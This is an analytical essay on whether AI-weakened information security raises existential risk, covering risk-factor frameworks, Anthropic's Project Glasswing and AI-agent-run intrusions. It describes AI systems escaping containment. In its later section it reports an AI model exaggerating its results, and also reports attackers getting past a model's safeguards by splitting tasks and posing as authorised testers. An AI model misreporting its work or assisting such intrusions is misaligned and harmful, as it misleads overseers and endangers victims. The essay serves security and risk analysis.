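# How AI-Enabled Weakening of Information Security Could Raise Existential Risk

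## What information security protects, and how its failure could add to existential risk

Information security means protecting information and computer systems from unauthorised reading, alteration, disruption or destruction. Hospitals, banks, power grids, armed forces and AI developers all depend on it. AI models can now find software flaws and carry out intrusions at a scale that used to require teams of experts. This raises the question of whether a general weakening of information security could increase the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

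No cyberattack so far has come near a global catastrophe, which is an obvious reason to doubt that weak information security adds to existential risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes cyber offence among six catastrophic risks from AI, yet grants that cyber risks are "not typically regarded as catastrophic". Chin defines "catastrophic" as harm on the scale of several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the global order. Chin's historical precedent is Stuxnet, a worm (malware that spreads from machine to machine without human action) designed to attack industrial control systems. In 2010 it reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which is far below that scale. Anyone who thinks weak security adds to existential risk therefore has to explain how future attacks would differ. Existing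 explanations mostly concern what attackers might reach, such as a dangerous AI model or the computers that warn of a nuclear attack.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*An Introduction to Information Security*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, names three properties that security should preserve. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. NIST also applies integrity to whole systems, which have it when they do their intended job free from unauthorised manipulation. Availability means that people who need the information or the system can access it promptly and reliably.

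Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A thief who copies an AI company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) breaches only confidentiality. The company still has its model, unchanged, and may not notice the theft for months. An attacker who shuts down a hospital's records system destroys availability, and everyone notices at once. Failures of integrity can be the most dangerous, because the system still appears to work. If a radar screen shows a false picture, the officers watching it may act on what they see, whereas they would know that a dead screen had left them blind.

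### From flaw to intrusion, and from report to patch

A typical intrusion starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The attacker uses an exploit, a method or program that takes advantage of the flaw, to gain access to one machine. That machine seldom holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker searches it for passwords and access keys, looks for a second flaw that grants an administrator's powers, and moves to other machines in the network until reaching one with the data or controls. Defenders can stop the intrusion at any step, for example by limiting what each account may do so that a stolen password gives little access.

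The first step in a hack need not be technical. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) gives the example of hackers who manipulated a small number of Twitter employees in 2020 to get their credentials. (Jeffrey Ladish then worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI.) The hackers, who were probably teenagers, used the credentials to get into Twitter's internal tools, and used those tools to take over the accounts of prominent people, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates. By contrast, states paid millions of dollars for Pegasus, a spying tool from the firm NSO Group that gave its users full control of a victim's iPhone without the victim having to click on anything.

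Many people look for flaws in order to get them fixed. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled such cases since 1988, divides their work into six phases. First, a researcher discovers the vulnerability. The researcher then reports it to the product's vendor or, if necessary, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch. The flaw and its remedy are then published together. The last phase is deployment, when somebody installs the patch on the machines that need it.

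In CERT/CC's list of roles, the finder, the vendor and the coordinator have finished their work by the last phase, and only the "deployer", whoever runs the affected machines, still has something to do. A vendor may write a patch within days, but a water company may still take months to install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers are using before the vendor has a fix available. Once the vendor has disclosed or fixed it, it becomes an N-day, and attackers can still exploit it on every machine without the patch.

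Publishing a vulnerability helps attackers as well as defenders. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from CERT/CC, says that knowledge of a vulnerability can increase attackers' advantage when the people who run the software cannot fix it. Faster discovery puts more strain on the disclosure process. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, reports government advice on disclosure as companies and agencies expect attackers with AI tools to find flaws at "machine speed", and many are considering overhauling how they handle reports and fixes.

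### Existential risks and the factors that feed them

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's ...". *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the forms this destruction could take: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, or an unrecoverable dystopia. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed a hundred million people but left the survivors able to rebuild would fall outside the definition, even though it would be among the worst events in history.

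Ord also uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that may not destroy anything by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the standard example. Such a war might not ruin humanity for good, but it could push the countries in it to use nuclear or biological weapons or to invent something worse. An existential security factor lowers the probability of catastrophe, as the reference entry *Existential risk factor* explains. Weak information security looks much more like a risk factor than a risk in its own right, since a hacked computer harms people only through whatever job it was doing.

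Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply Ord's term "existential risk factor" to AI. They dispute the assumption that AI endangers humanity only once it reaches human-level general intelligence. Their graph traces paths from the AI of the time, through its effects on society, to established sources of existential risk. The graph includes cybersecurity, but they think it affects existential risk only through relations between states, and they do not count it as a primary risk factor for any of the dangers they consider.

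AI could shift the offence–defence balance, which is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. This shift could increase tension between governments and lead to an AI arms race. An arms race tempts developers to skimp on safety and draws money and attention away from other dangers. If the tension leads to a war between great powers, they may use nuclear or biological weapons. Relations between states affect five of the six sources of existential risk in the graph, so a factor that acts only through those relations could still matter a good deal.

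Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that a nuclear first strike could become more likely if a state gains greater access to its adversary's intelligence, but also if it becomes better at protecting its own, presumably because the adversary then has to guess. They also point out that using AI for defence creates new weaknesses, because an attacker can mislead a security tool that learns from data by tampering with that data. In a medical example they cite, adding 8% faulty data to the training data of a system that recommends drug doses can change the dose by more than 75% for half of the patients.

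The graph is a sketch without probabilities, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any ranking of dangers based on it "speculative at best". A reviewer noted that cybersecurity also affects how states treat their citizens. They accepted the point but judged the effect too small to count as an existential risk factor. The bigger gap, viewed from 2026, is that the graph has no arrow for a stolen AI model or for an AI system that does the hacking itself.

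Later classifications divide the risks differently. Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) starts with AI systems that seek power against human wishes. It then lists ways AI could worsen other existential risks, such as making pathogens easier to design or helping a state find and destroy an enemy's hidden nuclear launch sites. In a further branch, Clarke names two risk factors, conflict and the decay of people's ability to tell what is true. Clarke does not list information security as a risk factor, though several entries in the classification depend on it. Clarke tries to distinguish conflict as a risk factor from conflict as "the final blow", but admits in reply to a reader that the boundary is fuzzy.

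Chin comes closest to treating cyberattack as a danger of its own. In Chin's account, the hazard is an AI model with offensive cyber abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences might be damage to critical infrastructure, broken supply chains or more conflict between countries. Chin classes these as first-order effects, whereas Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen see only an indirect influence. But Chin also notes that the path to harm is less direct than with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because the harm depends on the target. The release of a lethal pathogen is itself a disaster, while a successful intrusion could disable anything from a retailer's computers to a missile-warning system.

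### The argument that safe AI needs extraordinary security

Ladish and Heim describe a causal link that the 2022 graph leaves out. They regard artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least human-level ability across the board, as the technology most likely to cause human extinction, so whoever builds it should be extremely careful in developing and testing it. But that care offers no protection if a less careful group can steal the work. States and rival companies will have strong reasons to try, and some states employ the world's most capable hackers. Strong information security would make it harder for incautious groups to build AGI, and would also ease the competitive pressure on careful developers to hurry. The second benefit works through the arms race that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, but the first does not depend on relations between states.

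To explain why security must be "extraordinary", and not just as good as a bank's, Ladish and Heim point to the attack surface, the sum of all the places where an attacker might get in. The paper that introduced GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 31 authors, each of whom presumably had a laptop and some access to the model. The code ran on rented cloud machines. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many such machines, contains more than 20 million lines of code, any of which might hide a vulnerability. Attackers might also get in through suppliers, or by talking a help-desk employee into resetting a password.

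The historical record is not encouraging either. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets despite very high stakes. Between 2011 and 2013, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies and stole designs. A reader with experience at two of the largest technology companies replied to Ladish and Heim that probably no company could keep out a hostile state without a state's help. The reader thought real security would require hardware that the developer designs and makes itself, software with a formal proof (a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification), and a rule that any change needs the consent of more people than the expected number of spies in the building. The comment is anonymous, but it gives some idea of how demanding real security would be.

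These examples are good evidence that determined attackers get in, but not that catastrophe follows. The thefts of drone designs led to none. The claim that a theft of AGI would lead to catastrophe rests on two further premises: that AGI can cause extinction, and that the thief would handle it less carefully than the developer. If a reader rejects the first premise, the argument is only about industrial espionage, which is serious for companies and governments but does not threaten humanity's survival.

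### Five routes

A failure of information security could feed an existential catastrophe in at least five ways.

| Route | What fails | How a catastrophe could follow | Direct or indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen AI models | Confidentiality of the model weights | The thief removes the safeguards and misuses the model, or a careless rival catches up overnight | Direct, once the thief acts |
| AI systems that escape containment | Integrity of the systems meant to confine them | An AI system gains access to computers and tools that its developers never granted, and people lose control of it | Direct |
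| Failure of infrastructure | Availability of power, water or communications | Outages last so long and spread so far that society cannot recover | Direct in the extreme case; otherwise weakens the response to another danger |
| Compromised weapons and biological safeguards | Integrity of warning, command or screening systems | A false alarm leads to a nuclear launch, or a dangerous pathogen slips past a check | Direct for weapons; for safeguards, removes a barrier to another danger |
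| Agreements that nobody can check | Integrity of the monitoring equipment and its data | A country breaks a limit on dangerous AI unseen, or all parties stop trusting the limit | Indirect: weakens the response to another danger |

On a direct route, the breach itself starts the catastrophe. An AI system that escapes its confinement and that nobody can shut down is already the danger. Ladish and Heim raised this case in passing. In their opinion, a developer who worries about what a code-writing model might do, but relies on a Docker container (a common way of isolating a program from the rest of a machine), has not thought hard enough about how things fail.

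On an indirect route, a security failure leads to existential catastrophe only if something else also goes wrong. Suppose several countries agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and one of them hacks the monitoring equipment and cheats. The hack matters only if large models really are dangerous, in which case the other countries learn of the cheating too late. The risk from a long power cut is also mostly indirect. Countries have rebuilt after wars that destroyed far more than any cyberattack has, so a blackout alone is unlikely to end humanity, but a blackout during a deadly pandemic would cripple hospitals and vaccine factories when people needed them most. On indirect routes, defenders who fail to prevent the breach can still deal with the other danger.

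### How much a breach adds

The size of the effect on any one route depends on three quantities. Let b be the chance that the breach happens within some period, c1 the chance of an existential catastrophe if it does happen, and c0 the chance if it does not. Then:

P(catastrophe) = b × c1 + (1 − b) × c0

In an example with invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 3% if a breach occurs (c1) and 1% if none does (c0). If the chance of a breach is 10%, the total chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.2%. If attackers' use of AI tools raises the chance of a breach to 30%, the total becomes 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%. Tripling the chance of a breach therefore raises the chance of catastrophe by a third. With no breaches the total would be 1%, so breaches account for 0.6 of the 1.6 percentage points.

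Small differences of this kind add up if the danger persists. *What is existential security* argues that even a very low annual risk, if it never falls, practically guarantees a catastrophe given enough time. If the invented totals were risks per decade, the risk over ten decades would be about 11.4% at 1.2% per decade and about 14.9% at 1.6%.

The same formula can be rearranged as c0 + b × (c1 − c0), which shows that a given rise in b adds more risk when the gap between c1 and c0 is larger. With c1 at 10% instead of 3%, the same rise in breaches would lift the total from 1.9% to 3.7%. With c1 at 1.1%, it would lift the total from 1.01% to 1.03%, and hardly anyone would call that an existential risk factor worth much effort. Adding up the totals for the five routes would count some catastrophes more than once, because c0 for each route already includes those that the other four might cause.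 c0 may also change as b rises, since the same AI tools may help people guard against other dangers or may create new ones.

Of the three terms, c1 is the hardest to estimate. Security researchers can learn something about b by counting intrusions and by hiring people to attempt them, but for c1 they would need to know what follows a kind of breach that has never happened. If a thousand breaches, all alike and independent of one another, had produced no catastrophe, a standard statistical rule would put the chance of catastrophe per breach below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The absence of catastrophe from past cyberattacks therefore makes a high c1 very hard to believe for ordinary breaches of companies and government offices. But nobody has yet stolen an AI model that could design a pandemic, or forged a nuclear warning that its recipients acted on, so there is no track record for those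 cases. Neither Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen nor Chin attempts an estimate.

Even with cases to study, c1 would be easy to get wrong. Countries that steal each other's most powerful AI models are likely to be close to conflict already. Someone who compared such a world with a calm one might blame all of the extra danger on the theft, when much of it came from the hostility that led to the theft. c1 should measure only the difference the breach itself makes, with everything else held constant.

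## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the strongest flaw-finding model first

Fixing software flaws before attackers find them lowers the chance of a breach, whatever the breach might lead to. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing to help software makers do this on a large scale. It had trained a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that proved unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations, most of them makers of widely used software, instead of selling the model to the public. It hoped they would fix their own products before attackers had an equally capable model.

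### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model's strength in security comes from its general skill at understanding and changing complex software. By the launch on 7 April, it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into small working pieces of an attack and join them into a complete one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability and names it as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the release. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

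When a company calls its own product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises that product. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests that some of the AI industry's announcements about dangerous models amount to spreading "fear, uncertainty and doubt" at a time when developers badly need investors' money. Tests by outsiders are therefore stronger evidence about the model than Anthropic's own description.

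The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software (whose code anyone may read and reuse).

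IBM joined in May. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of them work in power, water, healthcare or communications, sectors barely represented in the first group. So most of the operators whose failure could do the most to cripple a society were not among the first to get the model, although they run a good deal of software made by firms that were.

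### From a suspected flaw to a confirmed one

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the most detailed study of Project Glasswing so far, describes how the model finds flaws. A user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model reads the code, proposes places where it might fail, tests those ideas and returns a report with a working exploit. For large codebases, Anthropic supplies extra tools that map the code, start several scanning agents and sort their findings.

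Memory-safety flaws, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, are the easiest to confirm. The right input crashes the program or sets off an automatic checker, so the model gets a clear result with almost no effort. A missing permission check is harder to confirm because the program runs normally, and only someone who knows what it is meant to do can tell that a stranger should not have been able to open a file.

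People then check the model's work. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of more than a quarter of the flaws they examined. One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have exploited it to forge the certificates that browsers use to check that a bank's website is genuine.

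Anthropic also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic had released to the public in February. Mozilla considered the new model as good as elite security researchers, though it did not turn up any new class of flaw, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

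Some of the increase may come from higher spending rather than a more capable model. Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and that earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. It is less sure about finding flaws, where the model's main advantages may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws matter.

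Whether skill or spending uncovered the flaws matters a good deal for the policy of withholding the model, though it hardly matters to a company that wants its software fixed. If cheaper public models can find the same flaws given enough spending on the search, a well-funded attacker never needed Mythos Preview to find them, but would still have had more trouble turning them into exploits without it.

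### Tests against undefended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos Preview at the time of the launch. In some of its exercises, a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

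Those exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

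The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. These omissions matter because AI attackers may be easy to notice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models then available tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *When AI leaves the lab*, British officials' account of a trial of such models in government cyber defence, notes more broadly that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real use.

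AISI's first results probably understate the capability of the model that the Glasswing partners received. According to Epoch AI, some testers used an early version, while the partners got a much stronger one in April. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that when AISI tested a newer version, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which the first version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend.

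Later models have stronger cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor that scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack exercises, compared with the 29.2% that Epoch AI lists for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's page also shows 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but each company's score comes from different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High" in the company's risk framework. OpenAI assigned this rating itself and responded much as Anthropic had, by limiting the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

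### What the public record shows

Test scores don't measure whether software became safer, so Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, examined the public databases where vendors and researchers record vulnerabilities. The study covers 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. It mainly compares 13 firms in Project Glasswing (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which could not have joined because Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control.

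For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk counts the vulnerabilities disclosed, N, and estimates:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

The firm effect controls for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than a small router maker, and the month effect controls for whatever changed for all firms at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with the model. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means disclosures at Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). A typical Glasswing firm disclosed 29 vulnerabilities per month before the launch, and the estimate implies about 36 more per month.

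The extra flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and disclosures of vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. Disclosures rose about as much for flaws that no automatic test can confirm as for flaws that are easy to confirm. The firms do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving a vulnerability's official identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

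These results assume that disclosures by the two groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Project Glasswing. But the groups differ. Anthropic chose very large companies as partners, while even the 27 best-known Chinese firms disclose only about five vulnerabilities a month each. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. Some evidence supports the assumption, since Mosk finds no sign that Chinese disclosure practice changed around the launch, and no effect when the analysis uses a false launch date one year earlier. Mosk also adds Russian firms to the comparison, but this adds little because the nine firms contribute only 10 vulnerabilities.

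The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China, a smaller and less certain effect. Mosk has to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have received the model in June, which excludes the steepest part of the rise. The two results are therefore compatible, but the true effect could be much smaller than a doubling.

It is also unclear how much of the rise came from people who had the model. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 internally found vulnerabilities a month before it had access and 32 afterwards. This increase is the study's best evidence that Mythos Preview made a difference, but internal finds account for only a third of the total rise, or about two fifths on a more generous count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with a vulnerability in 2024. Some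 of them may have worked for other Glasswing members. Others may have used public AI tools on well-known American products, in which case part of the rise has little to do with Anthropic's restricted model.

Vendors do not seem to have become slower at fixing flaws. Mosk rules out a slowdown of more than about 13% for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. Linux distributions, which package fixes for their users, still shipped them after a median of one day. But these figures cover only disclosed flaws. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The other flaws may be in a backlog that does not appear in the public record.

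Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, a fall Mosk calls "suggestive rather than established". The share can fall even if nobody has prevented an attack, because it also depends on how many flaws the firms disclose. For example, if attackers exploit 10 of 700 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 1,400 flaws and attackers still exploit 10, the share halves.

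The number of exploited vulnerabilities, which matters more for the chance of a breach than the share exploited, did not change measurably. Neither did the number of zero-days, of which the Glasswing firms have only about four a month. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk expects any drop in zero-days to come later, because attackers had largely prepared the April-to-September zero-days before the project began. The evidence so far shows that the firms fixed flaws that attackers were not using, and nobody knows whether attackers would ever have found them.

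The disclosures at least did not cause a visible wave of new attacks, which was a real risk because each one shows attackers where to look. The additional flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation. Public exploit code for Glasswing products also increased by about two thirds, in step with disclosures. Attackers may have had more flaws available than they had time to exploit. If so, AI tools that save them time could lead to more attacks.

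Two further limitations restrict what the study can show about security. Mosk counts the flaws that firms disclosed, not those that remain, so a product whose count doubled could have almost no flaws left or thousands. Models of flaw depletion are meant to distinguish these cases. The study also leaves out the patch gap, which could widen if the people who install fixes have many more to install.

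### Firms and countries without the model

Outside researchers, many of whom earn bounties by reporting flaws to vendors, had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk tracks 7,237 of them. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Researchers were as likely as before to remain active. Those displaced by AI apparently moved to code that had not yet been searched with the model, so some of the benefit reached firms outside the project. The evidence is not strong, because the researchers' output in Glasswing code had already begun to decline during 2025, and the shift amounts to about one fewer report every two years for a typical specialist.

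Chinese and Russian firms had to rely on weaker models. Mosk cites ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the two most capable Chinese models in the study, scored 21.4. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a private company. The excluded firms did not become less secure in absolute terms; Chinese vendors published more of their own vulnerabilities after the launch than before. But once attackers have models as good as Mythos Preview, they can target software that nobody has searched for flaws with such a model. People who build networks of hijacked devices already favour Chinese routers and cameras as targets, and those networks can attack computers in any country.

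Allied countries cannot rely on access either. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, then Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that reliance on another country's models is becoming a national security problem. For now, however, they blame most successful intrusions on basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

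This drawback affects existential risk mainly through relations between states, the channel that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen emphasised. A government whose rival's software gets safer while its own does not has reason to fear for its networks and to build or steal a comparable model. No study has measured whether Project Glasswing had that effect, but the possibility must still count against the scheme because the benefit to the participating firms is also uncertain.

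### How long the head start lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Project Glasswing began. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it performed about as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's broader index still puts the version the partners received well ahead of GPT-5.5. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricts high-risk cyber uses, so an attacker would have to get past its safeguards.

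By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open-weight models can also be very cheap. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable on that test.

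Counted from 7 April, a lag of 4 to 7 months would have ended the head start between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of forecast, because the lag it measured does not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. The first good test was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which AISI and its American counterpart assessed in July. The results on The Last Ones were:

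| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April–May 2026 | about 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest American closed models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Measured by average steps, Kimi K3 was roughly level with Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. It was much further behind at writing exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. The defenders' head start may therefore be nearly over for attacks on poorly maintained networks with known weaknesses, but may last longer for attacks that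 need a new and difficult exploit. These results come from one simulated network and one benchmark, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

Closed models have kept improving, so vetted defenders still have a better model than any that can be downloaded. They also pay less for it, since Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for Mythos Preview and charges $8 for Mythos 5.2. But a newer model does not help with flaws that are known but unpatched. By 22 May, six weeks into the project, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. That was early, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but several told Anthropic that they were short of people, and some asked it to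 slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities.

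## Attacks run by AI agents and the race to install patches

Since 2025, some attackers have handed much of the work of an intrusion to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to pursue a task over many steps. Investigators have documented several of these operations in enough detail to show what the agents did and which decisions people still made.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

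In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking technical requests and by pretending to be a security firm running authorised tests.

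The operators gave the model a target's name and access to hacking tools. According to Bricklayer, a security vendor, the agents repeatedly planned a step, called a tool, read the output and adjusted the plan, and a stored memory let them continue over several days. Nate, who writes a newsletter about AI, says Claude looked up known vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploit code, searched for powerful accounts, mapped the victims' internal networks and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Tools for each of these jobs had existed for decades, but a model that could coordinate them was new.

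Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, such as to approve the move from scouting to attack or to decide which data to take. Because the percentage measures effort, a person who does only a tenth of the work may still make every important decision.

Outside researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders or check its account. The techniques it described were also familiar, so it was hard to tell how much the model had added to ordinary automation. Anthropic admitted that Claude had exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches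 resulted directly from AI, according to its March 2026 annual report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

### How a fix shows attackers where to look

The evidence from 2026 is much stronger, and most of it concerns already disclosed flaws (N-days). Anyone can compare a program's code before and after a patch, and the lines that differ usually point towards the flaw. The maker's notes on what changed narrow the search further. Keeping those notes vague would help only a little, because the maker can't release the fix without releasing the changed code.

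People are slow at comparing the patched and unpatched versions of a program, and turning the result into a working exploit takes skill. Hindustan Times, drawing on Google's research, explains why AI is better suited to this work than to finding zero-days. To find an unknown flaw, a model may have to search an entire program, but with a patch, it has much less code to read. An attacker can also test each exploit privately on the unpatched version, which gives the model quick feedback.

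### PaperCut

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it published a notice about two flaws that together let an outsider without a password run commands on a customer's server. GreyNoise, a security firm that studies attackers by luring them to decoy systems, reconstructed what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next.

The attacker began with an empty workspace on the afternoon of 31 August. With the help of AI, the attacker compared the patched and unpatched versions, built a small test network, developed exploits on it and compiled lists of targets. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker broke into the first victim, in Australia. About two hours later the attacker had domain administrator rights there, which give control over practically every computer on an organisation's network.

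The main campaign started the next morning. The attacker used hundreds of agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, an OpenAI program that gives a model tools. The agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

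Most of these intrusions did not go very deep. The attacker collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 victims and more sensitive system secrets from 147, but gained full control as domain administrator at only 12. Seven of those 12 were in education, as were nearly half of all victims, and none were among the 30 victims in government, healthcare, or industry and utilities. However, GreyNoise notes that the attacker had not followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise's observations ended, so the small number of takeovers may reflect the attacker's priorities more than the victims' defences. Each takeover took between 5 and 144 minutes.

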